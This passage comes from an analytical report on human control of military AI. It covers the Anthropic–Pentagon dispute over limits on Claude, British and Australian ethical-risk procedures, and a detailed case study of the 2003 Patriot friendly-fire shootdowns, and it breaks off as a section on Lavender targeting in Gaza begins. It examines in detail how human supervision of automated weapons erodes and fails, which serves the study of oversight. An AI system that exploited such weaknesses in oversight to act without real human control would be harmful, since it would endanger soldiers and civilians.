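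Nothing made public so far transfers the senior review to the portfolio manager or the new command, so on paper the same officials still decide. But the command might both acquire autonomous weapons and use them in combat, and its success would depend on fielding many of them quickly. US Special Operations Command already develops and uses weapons, and the directive requires its commander to submit them for review, as the head of a military service must. The Pentagon could apply the same rule to the new command. However, the people planning the new command report directly to Hegseth, and his deputy grants waivers, which would make it harder for an under secretary to refuse a weapon.

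Hegseth also wants to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. This probably matters less for the senior review, because many such weapons are supervised defences and already exempt from it.

### Anthropic's conditions for Claude

A supplier can also judge whether a use of its product is acceptable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, asked the government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

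In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. But he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic's objection, unlike Asaro's, depended on how well the models performed, so better test results could change it.

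The government's case is about who should decide how the military uses AI. The White House memorandum, issued during the dispute, tells agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which soldiers depend. It also tells them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In the Pentagon's view, responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the operator and the chain of command. Unlike Anthropic's managers, the president at the top of that chain is elected.

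The government's argument is strong against a supplier who could alter or switch off a model during an operation, because that would change human control over the weapon from outside, and the commander might not know. The argument is weaker against a condition in a contract, because the government can read it beforehand and buy from someone else if it objects. Suppliers also know things about their models' failures that the reviewing officials need to hear, and they may be less willing to volunteer this information if they fear losing their contracts.

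Still, a supplier's conditions are a poor substitute for a public assessment. A competitor may accept work Anthropic refuses, and a company cannot easily check what happens on classified networks. A ban on autonomous weapons would also leave out much of the military's use of Claude. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran. None of these attacks involved an autonomous weapon if a person formally approved each one.

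The courts have divided over the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

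## The United Kingdom and Australia: legal review and ethical risk assessment in procurement

Britain and Australia must review the legality of new weapons because both have joined Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not accepted this treaty duty, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. Britain now also requires an ethical risk assessment for military AI, while Australian researchers have developed a voluntary one for project teams.

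### What a legal review can establish

Article 36 covers acquisition as well as development, so a state that buys a finished weapon has the same duty to review it as the state that built it. The buyer's lawyers check whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, whether it would cause superfluous injury, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. They may approve it on conditions, such as not using it near towns.

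More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but researchers usually estimate that only about twenty carry out reviews systematically. The number is uncertain because states need not publish their reviews and no international body inspects them. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence releases report on ethical use of AI* (2021) calls Australia "proactive" in reviewing new weapons, a claim outsiders cannot easily verify.

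An autonomous weapon does part of the work of distinguishing civilians from combatants, which a soldier with a rifle does alone. Lawyers reviewing the weapon therefore also need to know how often it makes mistakes, and in what surroundings. A software update can change how often it makes them. If engineers retrain the radar-hunting munition to recognise a new enemy radar, it may get worse at telling an old one from an airport's. A weapon that receives new software every two weeks would need 26 reviews a year, or a rule for deciding which updates need review. One solution would be to approve a standard of performance instead of a software version, and to withdraw approval whenever an update fails a fixed set of tests, but this would not work for a weapon that keeps learning after launch.

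Even a thorough legal review does not show that people will stay in control. Lawyers may approve a munition because a trained operator can abort its attacks. If the operator stops checking the munition's target labels because they have been accurate for a year, human control has weakened, even though the weapon and the law have not changed.

A weapon can also be lawful without being morally acceptable. No general treaty forbids machines from selecting human targets, so the supervised gun that guards a fenced strip of front line could pass a legal review even though Asaro would reject it.

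### Who approves a British project

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, applies to nearly all AI in British defence, from target recognition to language models in personnel departments. It therefore covers decision-support software, which the French guideline of 2021 and the American directive leave out. Because it applies only to AI, however, a weapon with a simple sensor and trigger, such as a mine, gets a legal review but no ethical rating.

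Each large organisation in the ministry, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that projects have proper checks but does not certify individual systems. Every year the organisation's board sends a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. The leaders responsible for a system must review its ethical risks and record their decisions. When a system passes from its developers to the force that will use it, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. This rule is sensible because the people who know a weapon's weaknesses often stay with the developers.

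A project team rates the ethical risk by its impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who has to approve the project:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical, and apparently also severe | The second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |

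The ministry's detailed guidance on scoring is in a second part of the directive, which is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for project teams. Some of it is known from *The UK's AI Principles*, a set of training cards that the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, helped create. Teams start with five questions: what they want to achieve, why they want to use AI for it, whom it might affect, where they will use it, and how it might fail. They must also consider the ethical downsides of not using the system, so Arkin's argument about sparing civilians is part of the assessment from the start.

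### A rating that assumes the safeguards work

The level of approval depends on the residual risk, which the ministry defines as the risk that remains if all controls are in place and "working as intended". This definition is a serious weakness for judging human control. For the munition near a town, whether the risk was low or high depended on how reliably the operator would abort a wrong attack. A British team that assumed the operator would perform as intended, which is the riskiest assumption in the project, could report the low risk and get approval from a less senior official.

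It would be safer to choose the approving official according to a project's risk without safeguards, and let that official decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The ministry says that AI used to apply physical force merits "special attention", as do novel and contentious uses, but whether such a project goes to the top of the department still seems to depend on its risk rating.

Other requirements deal with human control better. If a system can work at several levels of autonomy, the team must analyse its effect on people at every level. For example, if a weapon normally needs approval to fire but fires by itself during a mass attack, the team must assess both modes. Where software advises an operator, the team should identify other sources of information, which participants in the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues lacked. The ministry also requires the team to analyse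 how it divides tasks between people and machines, and to show that people remain accountable for the effects.

It sets no general standard for how well a system must perform, but suggests that in some cases performing at least as well as whatever the system replaces may be enough. The result of that test depends on what the system is compared with, and Asaro's reply to Arkin suggests comparing it with a human crew that uses the same software as an adviser.

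### Whether any task is off limits

The ministry refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, in its view, compliance with its ethical principles depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to carry out ethically, but considers it "much more likely" that a team could find an acceptable way to do so.

A British assessor can tell the team to add an operator or narrow the target profile, but no rule prohibits the task itself. The absence of such a rule amounts to a position on the moral question that Asaro and Heyns would reject.

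The ministry includes "targets of military action" among the people whose interests a team must consider. Neither the French nor the American criteria do this so plainly. However, the ministry separates harmful effects from intended military effects. An enemy soldier's death would normally be an intended effect, so a team could list the soldier as someone affected without asking whether being killed by a machine wrongs him.

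The directive also does not require anyone to be able to explain why a system made a particular decision. The ministry argues that such an explanation can be impossible with machine learning, and that tests can show the overall risk instead. Relying on tests is reasonable when deciding whether to buy a weapon, but less satisfactory after a wrongful death, when the victim's relatives want to know why the weapon selected that person, as Sparrow pointed out.

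### British experience so far

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems concluded that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible", and urged it to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. JSP 936 later addressed some of this criticism by setting administrative requirements for meeting that promise, but its cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished.

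The ministry has consulted outsiders more widely than France did. Its ethics panel includes Mariarosaria Taddeo, who compared official definitions of autonomous weapons, and Richard Moyes of the campaigning organisation Article 36, named after the treaty provision. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024), members discussed who would keep each project's risk log up to date and where the ministry would find the expertise to assess ethical risks. But the panel can only advise, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*.

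A shortage of qualified and experienced staff was still the greatest difficulty a year later, according to all the senior officers' first statements, which the UK Ministry of Defence summarised in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The summary calls the introduction of responsible AI "formative". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but teams struggled to turn the general policy into instructions for particular uses.

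The summary does not report how many projects received each rating, how many went to ministers, or whether anyone had refused or halted a project. It is the ministry's own account, not an audit. It is evidence that Britain has appointed people and set up procedures, but not that these have changed any weapon.

Evidence from suppliers is limited. The software company Kainos describes workshops in which its engineers and ministry experts listed a system's possible harms and chose ways to reduce them. Some of these measures then went into the project plan and the design. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that new assurance guidance for suppliers was to cover legal and ethical questions in line with JSP 936, but that this part was still in development.

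### Australia's System of Control

Australia argued in a 2019 working paper for the UN talks that it controls a weapon through many successive measures, not only through the person who fires it. These begin with law, policy and design, continue through testing, training and limits on each operation, and end with an evaluation after the action. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* lists the paper as *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

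One danger of passing a weapon through many layers of control is that each group may assume another has dealt with the difficult question. The tester may rely on the commander to keep the munition away from airports, while the commander assumes that the tester would have noticed if it confused one radar with another.

Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) identifies a more general gap between governments' ethical principles and their technical tests. There is usually no legal standard that defines what testers should measure. The System of Control is an attempt to fill this gap with a list of stages, but it sets no performance standard for any of them, and by April 2024 Australia had not published the principles the system was supposed to put into practice.

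### The Australian ethical method

The tools for individual projects came from a workshop in Canberra in 2019, attended by 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants posted ethical claims on an online platform, added evidence for or against them, and voted. In *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) turned the results into twenty topics under five questions: who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record its actions. The defence department released the method in February 2021 but said it was not an official position.

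Australia's method has three tools. Following a checklist, the project team describes the military context, the decisions the AI supports and how the AI works with its operators. The team then explains which ethical framework applies, brings in experts and tests the system. In a risk matrix, the team records each ethical risk and its proposed response. Larger projects whose ethical risk exceeds a threshold also need a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, in which the contractor explains how its software will meet the government's requirements. The Defence Science and Technology Group, the government's defence research agency, says this plan also informs legal reviews under Article 36.

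The following row shows how a team might use a risk matrix for the munition. It is illustrative, and its columns are simplified.

| Topic | Ethical risk | Proposed treatment | Person responsible | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human factors | Near a town, the operator trusts a wrong label and does not abort the attack | Add a second camera, move the decision point earlier, train crews with planted errors | Head of human-factors testing | Crews stop at least 27 of 30 planted errors, and do so again after six months in service |

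A row like this makes one person accountable for one risk and gives a result that would show whether the treatment had worked. But the team itself chose the figure of 27 out of 30, and another team could choose 20 and fill in the row just as correctly. There is also no obvious place for the objection that the munition should not choose targets at all, since no treatment would remove that objection.

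### A trial on an imagined command system

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) was the first formal application of the method. It examines a hypothetical command system based on a research project by Australia, the United States, Britain and Canada. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used the real system to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, which would normally need about 68 people. Murphy and Burke's rule for safe crew sizes would require at least 18 people, even if none of the vehicles carried a payload.

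The system's display leads the operator through nine steps, based on the law of armed conflict, before weapon release. This slows careless decisions, but whether it preserves real control depends on how much attention the operator can spare from the other vehicles.

Gaetjens and colleagues found that the defence department lacked adequate policies on accountability for decisions made by or with AI, on the training of operators and commanders, and on the data the software depends on. They also advised developers that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not be the best one for the person using it. A less efficient algorithm that reasons more like a person may sometimes help the operator more, and testing the machine alone would not reveal this.

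The study took one full-time researcher about three months and used parts of the checklist, but not the risk matrix or the assurance plan. Someone who had led the work on the method also co-wrote the study. The study shows that the questions can expose gaps in policy, but not that independent teams would reach the same findings or that a programme manager would act on them.

The method's later influence is hard to trace. When the method was published, the defence department was still reviewing the checklist internally, according to iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI*. SafeGround's *Australia Drags its Feet on Autonomous Weapons Regulation* quotes the MP Andrew Leigh calling Australia's approach to autonomous weapons "somewhat opaque".

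### Reassessment and the power to stop a project

Britain and Australia both treat ethical assessment as something to repeat, but only Britain makes it a duty.

| | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the ethical assessment | Compulsory | Voluntary, from a workshop report |
| What triggers a reassessment | A material change in scope or outputs, besides continuing review | No binding trigger; the method recommends assessment throughout the life cycle, including when people adapt a system |
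| Who can stop a project on ethical grounds | The approving official; staff must also halt a system that poses unacceptable risks | Nobody under the method itself, though a weapon can still fail its legal review |

Another British training card, also titled *The UK's AI Principles*, gives examples of material changes. They include moving a system from office work to operations, adding the ability to learn, and deploying it in a new environment with different legal or ethical implications. Moving the munition from the desert to a town would be a material change.

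A series of small updates to the signal library might never trigger a new rating, a weakness the American procedure shares. But the British ministry also requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an AI system is updated, and monitoring of its performance in use. These tests might reveal that the target profile has gradually become too wide, if somebody compares the results with those from the original version as well as the previous one.

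When significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or there is a catastrophic risk, the ministry's rule requires people to stop developing or using a system until they can manage the risk. They must also withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable limits. These requirements are stronger than anything in the French guideline, which has no rule for rejecting a weapon. However, the ministry's rule does not specify who must give the order, so a project manager who is behind schedule may wait for someone else to do it.

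It is also aimed mainly at machines that don't work as designed. To catch operators who have stopped checking a munition that does, the ministry would have to test crews as regularly as it tests software and treat a bad result as a reason to halt.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that the demand for human control is itself a problem because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They want commanders to treat advanced machines somewhat like subordinates under "mission command", in which the commander sets the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to proceed. In Australian military doctrine, command includes responsibility and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over part of what other units do.

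Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes putting this into practice through an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. The directive addresses situations in which live supervision works badly, such as when a swarm has too many members to watch, a cyber defence reacts too fast, or an undersea drone may do nothing of interest for weeks.

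For the munition, it could work like this:

1. Commanders, lawyers and engineers watch simulated attacks, slowed down so that they can examine each decision.
2. They consider what could go wrong, for example an ambulance parking beside the radar.
3. They write down what the munition may do in each case, and when it must break off.
4. Commanders with the necessary authority approve the directive and accept responsibility for it.
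5. After an attack, investigators compare what the munition did with what the directive allowed.

Deciding in advance gives people time to think, which a supervisor with three seconds does not have. The document would also make it harder for a commander to claim later that nobody had considered the ambulance. Boardman and McNeish, two Dstl scientists, point out in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that prior control may be the only option if an enemy jams the link or an attack comes too fast. They add that it then places a much greater burden on everything people do before the weapon is used.

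The medical comparison has two weaknesses. Patients decide about their own bodies, whereas a commander would be deciding about other people, who have not consented. A doctor can also interpret a patient's instructions when they do not fit the situation, while the munition can only follow its software. The comparison with mission command has a similar problem. Officers give subordinates freedom because subordinates can understand an order's purpose and can be tried for abusing that freedom. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

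The main objection is that "command" lowers the standard. The ICRC has called for effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. A commander who signed a directive the day before can meet a standard of "command" without being able to do any of these things. Heyns's comparison with a mandatory death penalty also applies to such a directive.

Six dimensions of human control, which Boardman and McNeish take from earlier NATO research, help to show what would be lost. They are freedom of choice, the ability to influence the system, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. A directive gives people plenty of time to decide, and careful simulation can improve their understanding of the system. But nobody can understand a situation before it happens. This matters more when the munition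 searches for longer or the area is busier.

Advance directives therefore seem useful as an addition to supervision, and as a substitute only where supervision cannot work and the targets are narrowly defined, as with incoming missiles. Devitt leaves open what limits each directive should contain and whether autonomous systems are predictable enough to operate under one. Before accepting a directive, an assessor could ask the programme team to prove that an operator could not supervise the weapon. Jamming might justify relying on a directive for the minutes when a munition is out of contact, but not building the munition without a radio link.

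## The Patriot missile friendly-fire deaths of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with its own missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet. American and British investigators examined what the crews saw and did, so the incidents show what an assessment of human control could have found in a real weapon, and when it could have found it.

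A Patriot crew operates the missile system from a truck-mounted control station. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises the attack. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon with a person on the loop.

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 in the morning, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol that showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The system had sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" signal, which friendly equipment answers automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed both men on board.

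The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry, which found many contributory causes. The Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have queried the aircraft in an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

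A person made the decision to fire. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator accepted the system's classification. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but the crew had no reason to wait. The missing IFF reply was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the system had already used it as one of its criteria for classifying the aircraft as a missile.

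John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, puts the crew's time much lower, at under ten seconds, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may measure different things. The difference matters because a crew with ten seconds probably can't wait for the track to change, as a crew with a minute can.

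The American investigation concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reports that the Americans involved on the jet's side believed the battery was an enemy one.

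It is not publicly known how the Patriot system had classified the F-16 or how close it was to firing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports, without naming a source, that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If so, the crew was not at its screens to supervise the battery.

Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, drawing on a history of the air war, describes other crews who manoeuvred hard, dropped radar decoys and called controllers in AWACS radar planes to get a Patriot to break its lock. The calls worked only if the message reached the battery before it fired, and a pilot who did not know whose radar it was could hardly count on that.

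### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was shot down, some Patriot units kept their launchers in standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a chance to check the target again.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, a ballistic missile appeared on the screen of a battery near Karbala. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a television reporter who had accompanied the unit earlier, relies on unnamed Army sources for what followed. The display showed a launch point in Iraq, an impact point on the battery itself, and several batteries tracking the missile. With seconds left, an officer at the battalion's command centre ordered the launchers made ready. Operators could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at missile or aircraft speed, but the interceptors launched before anyone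 checked.

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that an officer gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the Patriot battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer either did not know this or had forgotten it. The missile killed Nathan White, the pilot of a Navy F/A-18.

Investigators disagree about what the track on the screen was. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official summary, in which two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and each made the others more confident. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference created the track without any real object behind it, and the interceptor found the F/A-18 when it switched on its own seeker. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data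 recorders worked, so the disagreement may never be resolved. In either account, agreement between the screens was weak evidence of a missile, because the same fault could mislead several Patriot radars at once.

Here, too, people could have intervened, either by checking the speed before returning the launchers to ready or by aborting the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor, a recommendation Hawley considers hindsight bias. US Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

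According to Riggs, another crew intervened successfully that night. About 100 miles further south, a second battery's screen began showing the other F/A-18 in White's flight as a missile. The crew had orders to launch, but it had more time, and its officers held fire to examine the flight data. The next day the battery near Karbala saw fifteen supposed missiles at once and did not shoot, because its commanders no longer trusted the system. A veto was therefore useful to crews that had time and a reason to doubt the screen.

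### How control weakened before the war

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that units should not use the automatic mode.

The Gulf War of 1991 changed that. Ballistic missiles arrived too fast for an operator to direct every step of an engagement, and the Army first claimed that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Iraqi Scuds. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that the US General Accounting Office later estimated that Patriot had destroyed 9 per cent of the Scuds it engaged. By then the claimed success had made automatic operation normal. Hawley writes that the Army went on to use less experienced crews and give them less training.

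The Defense Science Board found that Patriot operation in 2003 was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley's 2007 report describes the culture as one of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often gave key positions to inexperienced people. The British board added that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to recognise generic threats, not false alarms.

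Crews also lacked facts that others in the Army had. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training courses and procedures did not include this finding. IFF had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. A battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. In Kuwait, Riggs watched a contractor burst into a command post shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

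These conditions match several alterations on the French committee's list, including automation bias, misunderstanding of the system and the gradual removal of people. They arose without anyone taking away the operator's authority.

### What an assessor could have found

| Stage | Fault an assessment could have caught | Evidence available then |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An automatic mode designed for nuclear war did not suit crowded airspace | Early studies, including Hawley's, found its rules too brittle for ambiguous situations |
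| Design | Operators had to handle whatever the software could not, with few points at which to influence it | An analysis of the operators' tasks, which designers largely neglected |
| Development and testing | Crews might not catch misclassified tracks | Tests had revealed the errors, but nobody tested the assumption that crews would compensate |
| Upgrades after 1991 | More automation required more skill, while training shrank | Reported near misses in 1991 and research on automation |
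| Deployment | Criteria were too broad, codes and radio equipment were missing, and false tracks went unreported | Intelligence on Iraqi weapons, a check of each battery's equipment, and reports from Jordan and Kuwait |
| Use after the first shootdown | Returning a launcher to ready could fire it | The system worked as designed, so a short rehearsal would have exposed the trap |

The last fault was perhaps the easiest to catch. Commanders had introduced the standby procedure as a safeguard during the war, and it changed the meaning of a routine order. A weapon needs to be reassessed after a change in procedure just as much as after a change in software.

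Other causes were much harder to foresee. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before take-off and found it working, and the crew had no warning when it later failed. In Kuwait, the contractor's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so even people who knew about them did not know what caused them. An assessor in 2002 could reasonably have predicted that a Patriot crew would eventually fire on a friendly aircraft, but not which aircraft or when.

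Hawley had made roughly that prediction in a 1992 working paper, and he recalls an Army investigator telling him that the paper "predicted everything that happened" in Iraq. His account calls for some caution because the paper was unpublished until *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), and people tend to remember the warnings that came true. But the test results and the original guidance against automatic mode do not depend on his memory.

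The Army's human-factors programme, MANPRINT, had assessed Patriot for about twenty years. Hawley reviewed the old reports and found that assessors had concentrated on controls and displays and relied on questionnaires and interviews, even as operators became supervisors of the system. When assessors did find problems with human performance, these were usually labelled training issues and deferred, and most were never dealt with. Patriot therefore had years of the systematic assessment that the French guideline calls for, but nobody measured whether a crew could overrule the machine correctly.

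A legal review would probably not have prevented these deaths, because humanitarian law protects civilians, not an army's own aircraft. Patriot would also have seemed fairly unobjectionable morally, since its main targets were missiles. But its moral acceptability depended on correct classification, because firing at an aircraft misclassified as a missile meant attacking a person.

### Nine intercepted missiles

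The strongest defence of automatic operation is that it worked against the weapons it was meant for. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending. Eight interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Army commanders credited the first interception with protecting 4,000 soldiers and a hundred helicopters. Nobody can say how many soldiers a hit would have killed, but intelligence officers had warned of chemical warheads.

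Critics thought this record overstated Patriot's performance. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), which reports an analysis by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, points out that the Iraqi missiles were slower and easier targets than Scuds, and that Patriot failed against low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board agreed that the Iraqi ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but argued that they were still demanding targets because of their short range and the wish to intercept them at high altitude.

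Two of the eleven American engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 coalition flights. The 18 per cent figure is closer to what a crew about to fire needs to know, though the rate per flight makes Patriot look much safer. With nine real missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, software that classified about 99.98 per cent of friendly flights correctly, mistaking just one in 4,500 for a missile, would produce as many false alarms as real ones, so the missile symbol would be wrong about half the time.

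Waiting longer before firing would have carried different risks in each case. If the Tornado's symbol had represented a real anti-radiation missile, waiting would have endangered the radar and its crew. The F-16's strike the next day damaged a radar without injuring anyone, although that may have been luck. Waiting for a ballistic missile would have endangered everyone under it. It would therefore have made sense to keep automatic fire for ballistic missiles and require more evidence before firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile. This rule alone would not have saved White, because those who shot him down believed his aircraft was a ballistic missile. They needed a quick, independent check of the target's speed.

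Hawley supports high automation against a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive together. Such attacks are a real danger. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid Air* reports that in June 2025, Patriot crews fired the largest salvo in the system's US history to defend Al Udeid Air Base against Iranian missiles. In 2003, however, the crews had only nine ballistic-missile engagements in thirty days, and they used a procedure suited to saturation attacks when nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

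### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. That prevented a third shootdown but, as Hawley notes, often left too little time to stop a ballistic missile. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, and no more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned whether the restriction would have let one through.

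The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, according to *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It prevents the system from attacking without the operators' explicit consent, even when launchers are not in standby. An order to take launchers out of standby, like the one that led to White's death, therefore no longer lets the system fire without consent. The control alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down consented to the attack. British officials recommended an IFF check with controllers after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

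Training changed less. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach operators how to question a classification. Hawley's team also demonstrated a course built on repeated practice with difficult cases. The results were good, but the Army bought more training equipment without adopting the teaching method, and its personnel system kept moving operators to other positions before they became proficient.

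Test results are mixed on whether the repairs worked. In 2006, crews tried new software meant to correct many of the wartime faults, and Hawley's team found that friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software mostly did not address these problems. A few years later, the Pentagon's chief tester, Michael Gilmore, found that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley disagreed a year later, reporting that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when crews met situations they had not rehearsed. Hawley's evidence is more specific because it comes from operational tests in which crews used upgraded software.

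### Accidents that no safeguard prevents

The sociologist Charles Perrow called some disasters "normal accidents". Scharre applies the argument to weapons:

1. A complex system has more possible interactions between its parts, its users and its surroundings than anyone can test.
2. If the parts are tightly coupled, one failure sets off the next before people can understand what is happening.
3. With enough use, even a very unlikely combination of failures will occur.
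4. Better design and training can therefore make accidents rarer, but cannot rule them out.

The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If there were two million, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of ending in a shootdown, the expected number of shootdowns would be two, and the chance of at least one would be about 86 per cent. No realistic test programme could have measured a failure rate of one in a million.

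Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. In the F/A-18's case, interference, a new standby procedure and an ambiguous order combined in a way that few people would have thought to test. In the Tornado's case, poor IFF, broad criteria and uncritical crews were all known or easy to discover. Calling that accident inevitable would excuse people who could have made it much less likely. Hawley, who also uses Perrow's term, points out that air traffic control and aircraft carriers manage dangerous technology reliably by staying alert to small errors. He did not think Army missile units met that standard.

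The Navy had a similar accident in December 2024. Hours after the first strikes of a new campaign, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes both incidents to several factors, again including a crew under stress.

If some accidents will happen anyway, an assessor must also consider how much damage a weapon can do before somebody stops it. Scharre argues that people were valuable in 2003, even though they failed to prevent the deaths, because they noticed something was wrong and stopped firing. A fully autonomous battery with the same fault could have kept firing until it ran out of missiles. One way to limit that damage with Patriot is to cap the number of interceptors it can fire without renewed human approval.

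## Target-recommendation software in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers reportedly took seconds to approve bombing a person in Gaza, working from lists produced with software called Lavender. The Patriot crews had to decide that quickly because a missile seemed to be heading for them, but officers targeting a suspect at home at night faced no such deadline. Lavender counts as a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon because it does not fire weapons and a person formally authorised the strikes.

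### The officers' account and the army's reply

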